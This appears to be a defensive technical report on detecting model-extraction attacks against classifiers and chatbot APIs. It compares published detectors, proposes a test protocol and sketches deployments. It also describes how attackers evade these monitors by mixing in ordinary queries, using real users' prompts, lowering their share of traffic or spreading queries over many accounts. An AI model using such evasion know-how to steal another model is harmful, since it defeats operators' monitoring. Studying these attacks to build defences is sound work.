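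The victim is still a "labelling oracle", as Shafran and colleagues put it, but here the labels are most of what the attacker wants. Instead of querying the victim, the attacker could get answers from specialists or, at little cost and with permission, from a model whose weights are public. The fair measure of the theft is therefore how much better a surrogate becomes when it learns from the victim's answers instead of the public model's. That difference may be small for everyday questions and large for difficult programming or research tasks. The campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that some companies consider the difference worth millions of queries, although the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic.

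### An attack adapted to evade the MMD detector

Most published tests of the detectors described so far use attackers who don't try to evade detection, but Liu and colleagues tested their MMD detector against an adaptive attacker. They made two variants of MeaeQ, an attack that selects informative sentences from public text, and used them against a film-review classifier. One variant penalised sets of queries that differed too much from ordinary traffic. The other favoured queries close to the region that the detector accepts.

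| Attack | Windows flagged at a 5% share | Windows flagged at 10% or more | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.38% | 78.33% |
| Penalty for unusual sets | 70.0% | 100% | 67.43% | 70.07% |
| Queries near the accepted region | 78.0% | 100% | 67.09% | 70.87% |

Both variants gained little by adapting and lost roughly a third of the attack's benefit. The original surrogate was about 26 points better than guessing, while the adapted ones were about 17 points better. Queries that resemble ordinary film reviews were apparently less useful for training than the ones MeaeQ would otherwise have chosen.

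The gain in secrecy looks even smaller over a whole campaign. At a 5% share, each window of 1,500 queries contains 75 from the attacker. If the detector catches each window independently with probability p, the attacker sends an average of 75/p queries by the end of the first flagged window. This average is 89 for the original attack, 107 for the first variant and 96 for the second, so the more successful variant let the attacker send about 18 more queries. Real windows are not fully independent, so the true figures could be higher, but a modest drop in detection per window matters little when an attack lasts for hundreds of windows.

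Some of the drop may also be due to chance. The detector's other tests used 50 windows per setting in each run. If these rates come from a single run of that size, the fall from 84% to 70% is a difference of seven windows, which could easily occur by chance.

The experiment is still weak evidence that evading the detector generally lowers the surrogate's quality. It covers one task, one original attack and two variants, and the victim is a classifier that returns labels. Liu and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker could imitate ordinary traffic more closely while keeping more of the surrogate's quality. They describe the detector as a baseline for monitoring, not a complete defence against attackers who know it fully.

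An attacker can also evade the detector without choosing worse queries, in two ways that a test of query selection alone would miss. The first is to spread the same queries over more traffic, which lowers the attacker's share of each window. The main drawback for the attacker is the extra time. In the main tests, halving the share from 10% to 5% cut average detection by more than either MeaeQ variant did. The second is to send a chatbot prompts written by real users. These may escape notice without any adaptation, as SeqKD's mostly did in the benchmark with short windows.

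### A test protocol

*Model Privacy* notes that research on model stealing often lacks standard evaluation criteria, so an operator cannot assume that two published detection rates are comparable. The tests below use the operator's own traffic. The operator should first set the alarm threshold from ordinary traffic, as it would for live use, and keep it fixed for every test, because lowering it after seeing the attacks would make the defence look better than it is.

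The first attack to simulate uses prompts that real customers might send. These can come from a public collection or, if contracts allow it, from customers' own queries, but they must not overlap with the benign reference set. If the prompts match ordinary traffic, the detector should flag them at about its false positive rate. A much higher rate may mean that the detector is picking up an accidental difference, such as the date or formatting, which a real attacker might not share. This test shows how little protection the operator can count on in the worst case. The operator should then repeat it with prompts on one narrow topic and with generated prompts to see which attacks the detector catches.

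**Low attacker shares.** The attacker's share of queries in each test should match an attack that the operator fears. An attacker who sends 20,000 queries a day to a service that handles two million has a share of 1%, so a test at 25% would not show whether the defence detects that attack. Shares of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% cover a useful range. With 100 independent windows at each share, the margin of error on the detection rate is at most about ten percentage points.

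The operator should also record how many answers the attacker collects before the first correct alarm. Suppose the attacker sends 1% of the queries, and a detector that checks windows of 1,500 queries flags 1% of those windows. Each window holds 15 attack queries, so the attacker would collect about 1,500 answers on average before the first alarm. If the detector also flags 1% of clean windows, that alarm is not evidence of an attack. The operator should therefore report any detection rate with the false positive rate from the same period.

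To test the effect of a stale reference set, the operator should also run the detector on traffic that is newer than the set, for example by a week, a month and three months, and on traffic from just after a model release. The operator should keep the windows of traffic in their original order and run each one with and without the planted attack, counting a detection only if the alarm sounds with the attack and not without it. Liu and colleagues recommend regular recalibration and checks against recent ordinary traffic, and this test shows how often a particular service needs them. A further run with some attack traffic in the reference set shows what happens if a campaign began before the detector was in use.

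**Surrogate quality.** For each attack, the operator should train three surrogates from the same starting point:

1. one on answers from the undefended model
2. one on the answers that the attacker still obtains with the defence running, including whatever response follows an alarm
3. one without the victim, using the best data or answers the attacker could get elsewhere

The last of these follows from the argument by Shafran and colleagues that a test must separate the value of the attack from the value of the attacker's own data. For a classifier, it could learn from labels bought from annotators, and for a language model from a public model's answers. The share of the attack's benefit that survives the defence is

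(defended − baseline) / (undefended − baseline)

If the defended surrogate scores 76%, the baseline 70% and the undefended 80%, the attacker keeps (76 − 70)/(80 − 70), or 60%, of the benefit. When the undefended score is barely above the baseline, this fraction is unreliable, and the attack may not have been worth stopping. Training each surrogate several times with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between scores is noise.

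The operator needs to measure, in the same runs, how much the defence degrades customers' answers. Xian and colleagues propose using an *adversary-benignity curve* to judge each pairing of attack and defence by what the attacker gains and what ordinary users keep. The operator can plot one point for each strength of the defence, with the surrogate's score on one axis and the quality of customers' answers on the other.

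Someone who did not build the defence should try to defeat it with full knowledge of how it works. The tester should have a fixed amount of time, computing power and queries, and should report both failed and successful attempts. The query limit must be higher than the number the original attack used, because an attacker who is harder to notice can send more. For a language model, the tests should include long conversations, tool use and every language with substantial traffic, since Liu and colleagues did not cover these fully.

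Each attempt should produce both a detection result and a surrogate. If detection falls and the surrogate gets much worse, as with MeaeQ, the defence has made theft harder. If detection falls and the surrogate stays just as good, the defence has failed against that attacker, however well it did against the original attack. A less obvious problem occurs when the detector flags nearly every attack window but the surrogate is almost as good as it would be without a defence. The detector is then working, but the response to its alarms is too slow or too mild.

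## What query logs and model internals would add

A query log lets an operator combine weak evidence about an account over days or weeks. Access to the model's internals lets the operator examine how the model processes each query. Defenses that use either have done well in published tests, but nearly all the tests used image classifiers, and most assumed that an attacker has only a few accounts.

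### What an operator gains by remembering

The filter that Atli and colleagues built for a classifier of retina scans caught 99% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. With a log, an operator using a filter like this could count the flags for each account and wait for a pattern, instead of having to act on each flagged query separately.

| Account | Expected flags in 100 queries | Expected flags in 1,000 queries |
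|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 1 | 10 |
| Attack queries only | 99 | 990 |
| 5% attack queries, the rest ordinary | 6 | 59 |

If the operator acts on ten flags within 100 queries, an honest customer will almost never reach the limit, while an undisguised attacker will reach it after about ten queries. An attacker who mixes in ordinary queries usually stays below ten flags in the first 100, but a second limit of 30 flags in 1,000 queries would eventually catch that account too. The calculation assumes that false flags are independent. A clinic with an unusual camera might get one on every scan, so someone should review the account before banning it.

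Grouping queries by account also removes the dilution that weakens a window test. An attacker who sends 0.1% of a service's traffic may still send 100% of the queries on one account. Under the r²n rule for the MMD detector, an attack as distinctive as those the detector was tested on would stand out after about 25 queries from that account, compared with about 25 million in pooled traffic. The real gain is smaller because an honest customer, such as a law firm that sends mostly legal questions, also differs from the average of all customers. The operator has to set the threshold from the histories of honest accounts, because a threshold based on random samples of mixed traffic would make every specialist look suspicious.

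An operator with a log can also detect repeated queries, which attackers use to average out random noise in the answers. Stored hashes are enough to find exact repeats, but the operator needs embeddings or the query text to find near-copies. The operator can also use the log to limit an account's volume, ban the account, or search old traffic for a newly discovered attack and estimate how many answers the attacker took.

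An attacker with enough accounts can avoid much of this. If the operator needs 100 queries to judge an account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can send 100,000 queries before the operator has judged any of the accounts.

### Detectors that keep each user's queries

PRADA (2018) measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one from the same client. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a normal distribution for ordinary clients. An attacker who mixes natural images with slightly altered copies breaks this pattern, because each copy lies unusually close to its original. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances score low on a Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well a sample fits a normal distribution. It needs stored queries and the predicted classes, but nothing from inside the model. According to Liu and colleagues, PRADA detected every attack in the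 original experiments, with false positive rates between 0% and 0.6%.

SEAT, from 2021, looks for the altered copies more directly. It uses an encoder that gives similar images nearby vectors, and counts the pairs of images within an account whose vectors are closer than a cut-off. The operator bans accounts with too many such pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT's false positive rate in its own tests was below 0.05% across 13 sets of ordinary images, and attackers who adapted needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Needing more accounts would hurt an attacker who must pay or verify an identity for each one, but would matter much less to one who can open accounts freely.

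VarDetect compares a user's queries with the model's training data instead of with each other. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, built it in three steps:

1. The provider trains an autoencoder on the training images and on noisy versions of them, so that the two kinds get codes in separate regions.
2. The system keeps each user's last 100 queries and encodes them.
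3. It uses MMD to compare those codes with the codes of the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

This applies the window test's statistic to one user at a time. It requires the training data but not the victim's weights. The table gives the accuracy of surrogates from attacks limited to 100,000 queries, first without a defence and then with VarDetect blocking each attacker at the first alarm.

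| What the victim classifies | Random synthetic images | Altered real images | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 81.1% → 12.2% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 94.0% → 6.7% |
| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 92.6% → 15.7% |

VarDetect reduced the accuracy of the surrogate models from two of the attacks almost to chance. It did much less against attackers who query with altered real images, probably because they start with some genuine examples and can train a fairly accurate surrogate before VarDetect flags them.

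The alarm threshold in these tests was also strict. At that setting, VarDetect flagged honest users who sent images of clothes or traffic signs of types the model had not learned. With the threshold doubled, VarDetect no longer flagged these users and still caught all three attacks, but Pal and colleagues give their main accuracy results for the stricter setting.

An attacker can evade VarDetect by mixing in enough ordinary queries, but not by slowing down, since the queue holds an account's last 100 queries however long they take to arrive. On the clothing task, VarDetect caught attackers whose queries were 15% hostile but missed those at 5%. An attacker at 5% has to send 20 queries for each hostile one, which may be expensive on a paid service. The detector also doesn't check an account until its queue is full, so it would miss an attacker who abandons each account before sending 100 queries.

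### Charging more as an account extracts more

Calibrated proof of work requires an account to solve harder puzzles when it has extracted more information than an ordinary user would have by then. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) estimate that information with a method from privacy research.

The provider divides its training data into parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. For every query the teachers vote on the class. The query costs little if they agree and more if they are split. The cost depends on the chance that random noise added to the votes would change the winner, which the method estimates as

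½ · Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ the number for each other class and σ the size of the noise. The complementary error function, erfc, falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. With 50 teachers and σ = 2, a unanimous vote gives practically zero, while a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24.

The server adds each query's cost to the account's total and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. Dziedzic and colleagues say the server stores a single number for each user, although the comparison also needs a count of queries. Neither number contains query text. The provider needs the training data to build the teachers but can leave the victim model unchanged.

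The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The surrogate in the first row comes from training on an ordinary user's queries and answers.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| MixMatch, real task images | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Altered real images | 9,000 | 148 s | 200 s | 30.5% |
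| Knockoff Nets, other photographs | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| Data-free attack | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2.95 million s | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff Nets attack take 161 times as long. They hardly affected the MixMatch attack, which combines the victim's answers with an equal number of unlabelled task images. The MixMatch attacker spent no more time on the puzzles than a customer would and got the best copy.

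Even the large increase may not be expensive. If one rented core can solve the Knockoff Nets attacker's puzzles in those 23,921 seconds, the attacker would pay 33 cents at five cents an hour. An attacker can also split the attack between accounts. Because the work required rises exponentially with each account's excess, ten accounts with a tenth of the excess each would do far less work in total than one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the work for each query separately in that case, which would make the defence stateless, but leave that version for future work.

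### Using the victim's internal features

An image classifier turns its input into a series of intermediate values, or features, before it chooses a class. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that compares the features of a query with those of typical training images.

For each class, the provider picks the training images that the model classifies most confidently as anchors, 100 per class for CIFAR-10. When a query x arrives, the system takes the predicted class and computes, for each layer l and each anchor xⱼ of that class,

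‖F_l(x) − F_l(xⱼ)‖

where F_l gives the features at that layer. With five layers and 100 anchors, this produces 500 distances. A small network, trained on the victim's own data and a sample of outside images, uses them to judge the query. The alarm depends on the average verdict over a batch from one client.

The CIFAR-10 comparison includes PRADA and SEAT. In each cell, the first figure is for batches of 50 queries and the second for batches of 500.

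| Batches flagged | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered real images | 0%, 100% | 9%, 91% | 90%, 91% |
| Knockoff Nets | 0%, 28% | 6%, 55% | 80%, 90% |
| Data-free attack | 0%, 30% | 12%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
| Ordinary images, highest rate | 0%, 36% | 0.2%, 0% | 4.1%, 0% |

FDINet's main advantage is speed, since it usually needs only 50 queries to detect an attack. PRADA had a 36% false positive rate, far above the rates in its original tests, and missed most attacks that did not rely on altered real images.

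The comparison may favour FDINet because, for three of the four tasks, its sample of outside images came from the same collection as the Knockoff Nets attacker's images, although the two sets did not overlap. A close match does not seem essential, since on the fourth task, a face classifier where the collections differed, FDINet still flagged 84% of Knockoff Nets batches of 50 and 93% of batches of 500.

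Yao and colleagues write that FDINet does not depend on historical queries or make assumptions about the victim model. But in practice it needs the victim's features and private training data, and it has to keep a short record of each client's queries to form a batch.

FDINet's test for colluding accounts needs a much longer record. Queries from the same attack tend to produce similar distances, so the test compares the average distances of two clients. If the difference is not statistically significant, FDINet treats the clients as colluding. In a simulation of 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, the test's reported accuracy was above 91%.

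There are two problems with relying on this result. Each client sent 50,000 queries, as many as an entire attack in the main tests, whereas a real attacker would use many accounts to keep the number of queries from each one small. Two honest customers who send the same kind of image would also show no significant difference, so the test makes sense only for accounts already under suspicion. Even then, a lack of difference may just mean that there is too little data.

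### Altering answers with QUEEN

QUEEN also uses the victim's features, but it measures how much of each class an account has explored. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, map the features to points on a plane, where the training images of each class form a cluster with centre c and average distance d from the centre. A query at point z has the sensitivity

s(z) = ½ · erfc((‖z − c‖ − d) / d)

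which is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at distance d. Their tests suggested that images near the centre are the most useful for training. Each recorded query covers a small disc on the plane, and QUEEN adds up the discs:

coverage = (r² / d²) · Σ s(z)²

where r sets the basic size of a disc. The system stores the points but not the images. Once an account has covered more than a set share of a class, 20% in the main tests, QUEEN starts returning false probabilities for queries near the centre. For queries outside the main cluster, it distorts the probabilities from the start, pushing them as far as it can without changing the predicted class.

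The false probabilities are meant to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. The provider trains several "shadow" models to guess what the surrogate currently predicts. If their average prediction is h and the victim's is y, QUEEN aims to return

2h − y

Suppose the shadow models give two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the victim gives 0.7 and 0.3. The victim's output would train the attacker's surrogate to raise the first probability. QUEEN instead returns 0.5 and 0.5, which trains the surrogate to lower it by the same amount. When the formula gives invalid probabilities, QUEEN uses the closest valid direction.

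The table shows the accuracy of surrogates from 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| How the attacker uses the answers | No defence | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the probabilities as given | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| Repairs them with the D-DAE+ attack | 87.4% | 50.2% |
| Keeps only the top label | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Repairs them with the pBayes attack | 87.4% | 84.2% |

An attacker who uses QUEEN's probabilities as given gets a useless surrogate, but one who first repairs them with pBayes, which estimates the original probabilities statistically, loses only 3.2 points of accuracy. Customers lose nearly as much, since the victim's accuracy falls from 92.7% to 90.0%. An attacker who keeps only the labels, which takes no skill, still reaches 81.2%. QUEEN therefore offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it, even though it needs more access than almost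 any other defence here.

Neither FDINet nor QUEEN would transfer easily to a chatbot, because both compare a query with training examples of its predicted class, and a chatbot's answers have no classes.

### How PRADA and SEAT did on text

Liu and colleagues tested PRADA and SEAT on the 14 pairs of attack and service they used for their MMD detector. They first adapted both to the same conditions, with windows of 1,500 queries, the same text encoder, and thresholds set from ordinary traffic.

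| Attacker share | PRADA | SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 64.5% |
| 25% | 58.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Average for 5% to 100% | 49.3% | 77.5% |

PRADA and SEAT both did worse than MMD, which averaged 90.5% detection at a false positive rate of 0.3%. They did even worse when they judged streams or accounts instead of mixed windows, under rules close to their original ones. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not distinguish attacks from benign use. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers' accounts.

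These results are good evidence against using either detector on text, but they don't cleanly test what logs add, because PRADA and SEAT were designed around images and text attacks may not leave the same traces. SEAT is designed to detect queries that resemble each other unusually closely. When it raised alarms only for too many similar queries, it caught 64.3% of windows made up entirely of attack queries, as it would if it worked on nine of the 14 pairs and failed on the other five. When it also raised alarms for too few similar queries, it caught 100%. This suggests that the attacker's queries were sometimes more varied than the customers', perhaps because Wikipedia sentences cover more subjects than film reviews do.

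The pooled windows also discarded accounts and individual query histories, which a log would preserve. PRADA's original method follows one client's queries in order, and SEAT's looks for pairs of queries within an account. Even the tests under the original rules had to simulate benign users with queries from public datasets, so they could not show whether a real customer's habits help distinguish that customer from an attacker.

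A cleaner experiment would run one statistic on the same real traffic twice, once pooled and once grouped by account, and allow the same number of false alarms each time. Khilar's study comes closer. On campaigns of generated maths questions, its account-based detector beat the pooled MMD test by 19 points, but the two use different statistics, so the whole gain can't be attributed to account records.

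### Keeping a running summary instead of the queries

An operator that wants some memory without a store of customer text can keep a count and an average for each account. A text encoder turns each query into a vector e, and the system updates the account's average m after n earlier queries:

new m = m + (e − m) / (n + 1)

It then deletes the query and its vector. A vector of 384 numbers takes about 1.5 kilobytes, so a million accounts would need about 1.5 gigabytes. The operator can compare each average with those of established customers and investigate accounts that are both unusual and busy.

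A plain average has two technical weaknesses. The first is that old queries can hide a new attack. If someone steals an API key after its owner has sent 10,000 honest queries, the thief's first 500 queries make up less than 5% of the average. A decaying average avoids this by giving each new query a fixed weight:

new m = 0.99 · m + 0.01 · e

After 500 queries, the thief's traffic would make up over 99% of this average. The operator can keep both averages, since the plain one is better for detecting an attack spread thinly over months.

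The second weakness is that very different sets of queries can have the same average, so an attacker who sends equal numbers of queries on opposite sides of ordinary traffic would look normal. MMD avoids this by averaging a larger set of features derived from the vectors. An operator can approximate those features with a few thousand random functions and keep their running average instead, which takes more storage.

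The privacy protection is also weaker than it looks. After one query, the average is simply that query's vector. Later, anyone who has copies of the average from before and after a query can recover its vector exactly:

e = (n + 1) · new m − n · m

For example, if one coordinate of an account's stored average was 0.200 after 99 queries and is 0.203 after 100, the last query's value was 100 × 0.203 − 99 × 0.200 = 0.5. Ordinary backups could contain both averages. The recovered query vector may reveal much of what the customer wrote, and even an average over many queries can show that an account asks mainly about cancer or divorce. The defender would reduce the risk by holding the first 50 or so queries in memory before writing anything to disk, updating the stored average only in batches, and deleting it after a fixed period. These steps don't help if the contract forbids keeping anything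 derived from a prompt.

A summary also gives the operator poor evidence when a customer appeals a ban, because it doesn't show which queries moved the average.

Calibrated proof of work is one published use of a running summary. Another is OSD, a defence for object detectors, which are models that locate and label things in an image. Li, Pu and colleagues describe it in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (2024). OSD selects about 20,000 reference points from the victim's training data and records which of them each account's queries have come close to. At one bit per point, this record would take about 2.5 kilobytes per account. OSD also keeps a query count and some recent data. It treats an account as suspicious if its coverage of these points grows unusually fast for the number of queries it has sent.

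OSD then slightly shifts the outlines of large objects in its answers to suspicious accounts. This should make an attacker's surrogate worse at finding large objects, so that it selects fewer images containing them. The mix of images an honest customer sends should not change. This second check generally reduced false positives, but honest customers under suspicion received wrong outlines while it ran.

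Each test used eight attackers and 20 honest users. The published accuracy and false positive rates imply that OSD caught 56 of 64 attackers and wrongly flagged eight of 160 honest users across eight tests on street scenes and everyday photographs. When attackers padded their queries with empty backgrounds or common objects, it caught about 41 of 64, assuming the same numbers of users. In the worst of those tests, it caught only one attacker in eight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with several accounts might avoid OSD altogether.

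### Comparing the options

The table sets these defences beside SAME and the MMD window test, which keep no record of earlier queries for each account.

| Defence | Signal | Kept for each account | Needed from the model | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME (2023) | Poor reconstruction, differing predictions | nothing | Training data, architecture, probabilities | Altered or natural images of complex scenes |
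| MMD window test (2026) | Shift in a batch of traffic | nothing | nothing | Small attacker shares, realistic prompts |
| PRADA (2018) | Unnatural distances between queries | Queries | Predicted class | Attacks that use only natural data |
| SEAT (2021) | Many similar pairs | Query vectors | A suitable encoder | Text, many accounts |
| VarDetect (2021) | Difference from training data | Last 100 queries | Training data | 95% ordinary filler, short-lived accounts |
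| Calibrated proof of work (2022) | Disagreement between teachers | A total and a count | Training data | Attackers with real task data |
| FDINet (2023) | Distance in internal features | 50 to 500 queries, or 50,000 to find collusion | Features, training data | Small colluding accounts |
| QUEEN (2024) | Coverage of each class | Points on a plane | Full access, training data | Attackers who use only labels or repair scores |
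| OSD (2024) | Fast-growing coverage | Coverage record, count, recent data | Features, training data | Padding, many accounts |
| Running average | Unusual average query | A count and a vector | nothing | Many accounts, realistic prompts |

### A text API under zero retention

Suppose a company answers 2 million prompts a day and has promised not to store any of them, though it still has its billing records. The MMD window test fits best of the detectors in the table because it can run in memory. A window of 1,500 prompts would fill about every 65 seconds, and the published false positive rate would give about four false alarms a day. The company should expect more than that because real traffic drifts.

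The benign reference set can't come from customers with zero retention. The company could build it from the prompts of customers who agree to share them, and check that the detector does not flag everyone else. It should also use billing records to look for new accounts that immediately send as much as their limits allow.

If the company's lawyers decide that its contracts permit keeping derived data, the next step would be to add a decaying average for each account. If not, the company can still hide the model's reasoning from customers who need only the result. It should assume that an attacker with real users' prompts will get past the window test.

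### A small image classifier run by its owner

Suppose a firm sells a retina-scan classifier to 300 clinics, which together send 5,000 scans a day. The firm owns the weights and training data and knows its customers, so it could use any of these defences.

The simplest good choice is the filter by Atli and colleagues, with a count of flagged scans for each clinic. At a 1% false positive rate, refusing flagged scans would block about 50 genuine scans a day. Counting them instead blocks none, and the firm does not have to keep any medical images. An average clinic sends about 17 scans a day, so the firm would have 100 from it in about six days. The firm can then telephone any clinic with too many flags, which is much better than silently changing a diagnosis.

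If attackers learn to pad their queries, a VarDetect-style queue of recent image codes would give the firm a second signal. FDINet might detect an attack sooner, but Yao and colleagues did not compare it with this kind of filter, so the extra work is hard to justify. QUEEN is a poor fit because it gives some customers false probabilities, and clinics may base treatment on them.

### A gateway to another firm's model

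Suppose a company runs a gateway that forwards prompts from 4,000 business customers to another firm's chatbot. The company has no access to the model's weights or training data, so it cannot use FDINet or QUEEN. It can see who sent each prompt, and its contracts allow it to keep text for 30 days.

The gateway should use that log. It could adapt VarDetect by encoding each customer's last few hundred prompts with a public text encoder and comparing them with a sample of its ordinary traffic. It should set the threshold for flagging an account from the histories of established customers. At a 1% false positive rate, each review will flag about 40 honest customers. Staff can check flagged accounts against billing records, limit the query volume of any that still look suspicious, and ban them only after a closer look. None of the studies above tested this combination, so the gateway should try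 it on planted attacks first.

If its contracts allow it, the gateway can also label each customer's requests with a stable pseudonym before forwarding them. The developer could then tell customers apart without learning their names, and stop serving one without cutting off the other 3,999.
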